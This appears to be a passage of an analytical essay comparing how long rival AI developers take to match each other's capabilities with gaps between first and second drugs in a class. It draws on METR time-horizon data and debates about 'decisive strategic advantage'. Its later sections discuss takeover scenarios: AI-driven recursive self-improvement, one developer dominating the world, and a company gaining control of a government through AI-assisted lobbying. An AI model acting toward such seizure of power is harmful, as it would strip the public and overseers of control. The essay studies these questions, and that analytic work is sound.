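Benchmarks saturate when the best models get nearly everything right, so the test can no longer separate them. If one model scores 97% and another 96%, they look almost equal, even if the first could also solve much harder problems that the test doesn't contain. Saturation therefore makes gaps look shorter, especially for abilities where AI has improved fastest.

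Test makers respond by replacing the easy tests, which makes scores hard to compare over time. When Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, although the models had not become worse. In June 2026 it upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights to favor agents. It revised the index again in September, and by early November it was using version 5.0.

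When an index changes its tests, a model can gain or lose first place without any new work by its developer. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same version of the tests. Even then, the result would depend on which tests the index includes. An index that gives more weight to agent tasks will show a longer lead for a company that is good at building agents.

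Using a fixed task avoids some of this. A proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check the Lean versions, so the two mathematical cases have the clearest dates. But they are also unusual in ways that affect how long their gaps can be.

### Why the famous pairs have short gaps

People remember these cases because two developers reached the same goal at nearly the same time. A result that nobody matched for two years is less memorable, so conclusions drawn from such pairs can miss long leads, just as a study of only the drug classes that gained a second drug would miss the classes that never did.

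Mathematics makes the problem worse, because a second proof loses most of its value once the first is public. A company that is six months behind will usually read its rival's paper and work on something else. It never publishes the proof it would have found, so the six-month gap can't appear in the record. Slow followers in medicine have more reason to finish, because a drug that arrives several years late can still earn a great deal.

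Researchers could get a fairer sample by selecting abilities when leaders first demonstrate them, before anyone knows whether a rival will match them. For example, they could list every ability that the main developers announce in one quarter, set a fixed test for each, and run all rivals' models on those tests every month for two years. They would count the abilities that nobody matched as well as those that rivals matched quickly.

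For mathematics, researchers could give a rival's model some of the problems from the 722 OpenAI papers without the solutions. The model would have to predate the papers or have no access to them, since otherwise it might recall the published proofs. This would measure what the rival could do, but researchers would still need the rival's internal records to learn when it began working towards that ability.

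## Which parts of the drug lesson carry over to AI

AI developers seldom publish the records that would show when they began working towards an ability, so the drug evidence is a tempting substitute. How far it applies depends on how alike the two kinds of development are. The nearest equivalent of a drug target is an ability that developers want, such as hacking or long reasoning, or a training method that might produce it. Validation corresponds to the first convincing demonstration of the ability, and approval to the release of a model that has it. The main differences don't all push the gap the same way:

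| Feature | Drugs | AI | Effect on AI gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from working product to market | Years of required trials | Weeks or months | Shorter |
| Knowledge of methods | Public patents, many published trials | Mostly secret | Longer |
| Legal protection | Rivals need a different molecule | Rivals can usually use the same method if they learn it | Shorter |
| Possible rivals | Many companies can make a molecule | Few have enough computing power | Longer |
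| Routes to the goal | One target per class | Often several methods | Shorter |

### What the differences do to the gap

The most important difference is probably that AI has no required trials. A drug company that starts its trials on the day a rival wins approval will rarely finish in under four years. An AI developer faces no such minimum, so even an imitator can release soon after the leader.

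Trials also give rivals a long warning. Good results for compactin in patients, for example, were widely read six years before the FDA approved the first statin. An AI developer may go from its first internal success to a release in a few months, and its rivals may learn of the ability only on release day. So rivals that wait for proof start later, relative to the release, than they would in medicine. The later start adds months to the gap, which is less than the years saved by not running trials.

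Drug patents describe the molecule, and companies publish many of their trial results. AI developers used to be fairly open too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences.

The leading developers now reveal much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

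Bostrom argued that if every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences would come mainly from computing power and data. Secrecy adds differences in method, which should lengthen the gaps between developers. Yet the leading developers are often only weeks or months apart. Either rivals learn or rediscover most of the secret methods, or those methods matter less than computing power. A developer that withholds results may have a longer lead than it appears to. Training on a rival's outputs and hiring its staff help a follower catch up.

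The need for computing power limits the number of rivals, and in the simple race model fewer rivals means longer gaps. But computing power is easier to redirect than a clinical trial. A company can't turn a half-finished statin trial into a cancer trial, whereas OpenAI put a large group of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing a rumor. The cost of computing power keeps outsiders away more than it slows rivals that already have it, so it should lengthen the gap between the leaders and everyone else more than the gap between first and second place.

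Every statin acts on the same enzyme, while AI developers can often reach the same ability by different methods. Two models built by different methods are more like a statin and an older cholesterol drug than like two statins. The approval gap covers only drugs in the same class, but the capability gap includes any model that reaches the same ability. That difference alone should make AI gaps shorter.

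Having several methods also makes it less likely that all AI developers fail together. When a drug target is wrong, every company that chose it fails, whereas AI developers whose method stops working may be able to switch to another. They could still crowd onto one unproven idea, as drug companies did with TIGIT.

### What a company gains by hiding a result

The gap between a leader and its rivals may be short because the rivals learn from a demonstration where to work, or because they were already working there. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to hide a new ability. Hiding it keeps rivals from learning where to look, but doesn't slow a rival that is already looking there.

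The drug evidence is stronger for early starts than for companies reacting to each other's results. In the late 1990s, at least 65% of the drug classes that attracted a rival already had one in human trials when the first drug was approved. Companies also respond to each other's results, but the effects Cunningham and colleagues measured were modest. A company that assumes its rivals are waiting for it to show what works will often be wrong.

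An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer can hide a new ability for six months. A rival that would have started work as soon as it saw the ability is delayed by the full six months. A rival already at work might be delayed by only one month, if seeing the demonstration would have saved it about a month of wrong turns. If there is a 65% chance that some rival is already at work, the average delay is 2.75 months. If the chance is 90%, the average falls to 1.5 months.

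The 65% may be too high for this purpose, because some of those rivals were probably responding to the first drug's early results in patients. A demonstration in AI corresponds to those early results. There is less evidence about which rivals had started work before that point, although patent dates and Mirati's KRAS program suggest that some had.

The recent mathematical results include examples of both. If Anthropic's dates are right, silence from OpenAI would not have stopped Anthropic from finding a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But tighter secrecy might have delayed OpenAI's work on the fluid equations, unless OpenAI would have tried them anyway because its model had improved.

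The line between working on a problem and not working on it is also less clear in AI. A drug company has to choose a target years in advance, while a developer that trains a strong general model is preparing to solve many problems it hasn't chosen yet.

A company can also hide its method while revealing that the method works, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic's redactions had a similar effect. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so rivals could learn that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research without learning exactly how.

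### How much capability a gap represents

The Tufts median gap between the first and second drugs in a class was 2.3 years for classes that opened from 2005 to 2011, roughly a fifth of the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to develop. When the second drug arrives, it does much the same as the first, which hasn't changed in the meantime. In AI, the leader keeps improving, so a rival that matches the leader's score from three months ago is still behind by however much the leader has improved since.

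METR's time horizon is one way to express the difference. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

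The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. In between, METR (2026) put it at 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. If the follower is on the same path as the leader but later, the ratio of their horizons is

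advantage = 2^(gap / doubling time)

This gives:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month gap | Advantage from a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.3 months | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. A rival three months behind such a model would be at about 15 hours, and one six months behind at 8.5.

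A three-month lead today therefore gives about the same advantage as a six-month lead did at the old pace. If the gap between two developers had shrunk from six months to four while the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the leader's advantage would have grown from 1.8 times to 2.2. The follower would be fewer months behind, but the difference in what the two models could do would have increased.

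These factors depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error would mean a six-month gap gives an advantage of between 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error largely cancels out when comparing two models, because it affects both. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

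A factor of two is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, whereas longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Most models from early 2024 were still in the easy range, so a twofold lead among today's models probably reflects a larger difference in ability than it did then.

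METR's results may not carry over to real work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the leader and the follower both fall short by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. If real abilities grow more slowly than test scores, each month of lead is worth less than the table suggests.

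A leader might also want to use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs another six months to make a finished system controllable. If it were three months ahead and paused for six to do that work, it would end up three months behind. At the current pace, its rival's horizon would then be 1.8 times as long as its own.

### Can a short lead be decisive?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term has since spread beyond philosophy. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats it as important for understanding how Silicon Valley thinks about AI.

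Whether one developer gains such an advantage depends on how quickly AI improves relative to the leader's head start over the next developer. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, a rival several months behind would be too late, but if the change took decades, several developers would go through it together. Bostrom thought a lead of months could be enough even if the change took longer than a few days.

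The researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the book led by Katja Grace (2014). He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize the world's resources. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

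The required jump depends on where a company starts. One that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredth of the increase. Grace raised a separate problem, which is that until the leader produces more progress than everyone else combined, most progress comes from the others, so they must be improving quickly too.

The atomic bomb shows how hard it is to learn from history whether a lead gives a decisive advantage. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not take over the world. It may still have had a decisive advantage, since that means the ability to dominate, whether or not anyone uses it. One participant in the discussion thought the United States could have taken over by attacking early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

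Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that AI progress doesn't have to be sudden for a lead to be decisive. In his view, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier at several points in the past 300 years. A new type of warship, for example, could sometimes beat a whole fleet of the old type. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, in which a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

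A developer that used everyone else's public discoveries while keeping its own secret could build such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage this way. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a related argument from the Gulf War, when a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.

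Some of Kokotajlo's comparisons are loose. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. He also imagines sending 1939 Germany back to 1910 to fight the whole world, although its army depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. A lead in AI may likewise be worth less until its owner has the factories and supply chains to use it.

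Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A rival that is 120 discoveries behind and makes 40 a year is three years behind. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the rival makes 400 a year and needs less than four months to make the same 120. So leads in time tend to shrink as progress speeds up.

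He compared two projects to cars that join a highway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates with its own engine, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind provides most of the push for both, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks. The wind stands for public discoveries, which help every project. He concluded that a leader will struggle to keep a lead of several years if it makes only a small part of all progress itself.

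A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If it does, his correction is less damaging than it looks, because a lead can get shorter in time while staying the same in ideas. For example, a three-month lead today can contain as many ideas as a six-month lead did two years ago.

Christiano's position was also closer to Kokotajlo's than it first seemed. He agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for instance by using advanced AI to lobby.

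The newest arguments concern AI that speeds up AI research, which has no close equivalent in medicine. A successful drug brings in money but doesn't help invent the next one. The research organization RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that lasts because better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found signs that part of this loop is already running. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought the speed-up probably came mostly from AI doing research, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

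Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think the first step was much stronger than he had believed. They changed his view of the second less, because experiments need computing power, and a shortage could slow progress later even if AI did all the researchers' work. Overall, he thinks the evidence favors accelerating progress but "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects AI research to become two to three times faster once AI can do all of it.

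If progress speeds up, a short lead can become very valuable, provided it doesn't shrink. At today's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead gives a 1.8-fold advantage. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the advantage from the same lead would rise to 3.2-fold, and at 0.9 months it would be about tenfold. But if the follower sped up early enough to cut its delay in proportion, from three months to 1.5 and then to about three weeks, the advantage would stay at 1.8-fold.

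Whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks depends on where the extra speed comes from. If each developer's research speeds up only when its own models improve, the follower speeds up in the same way three months later, and the leader's advantage grows. Secrecy makes this more likely, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for this reason. If developers learn quickly from each other, or if anyone can rent a model good enough to speed up research, the delay shrinks. A shortage of computing power would help whoever owns the most of it, who may not be the current leader.

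A short lead could therefore still become a decisive advantage, but only if progress is fast and the leader keeps most of it to itself. The lead has changed several times in 2026, which makes it unlikely that a feedback loop is already strong enough to lock in a winner. However, the acceleration that METR found is only about a year old, and rankings of released models leave out whatever developers are holding back.
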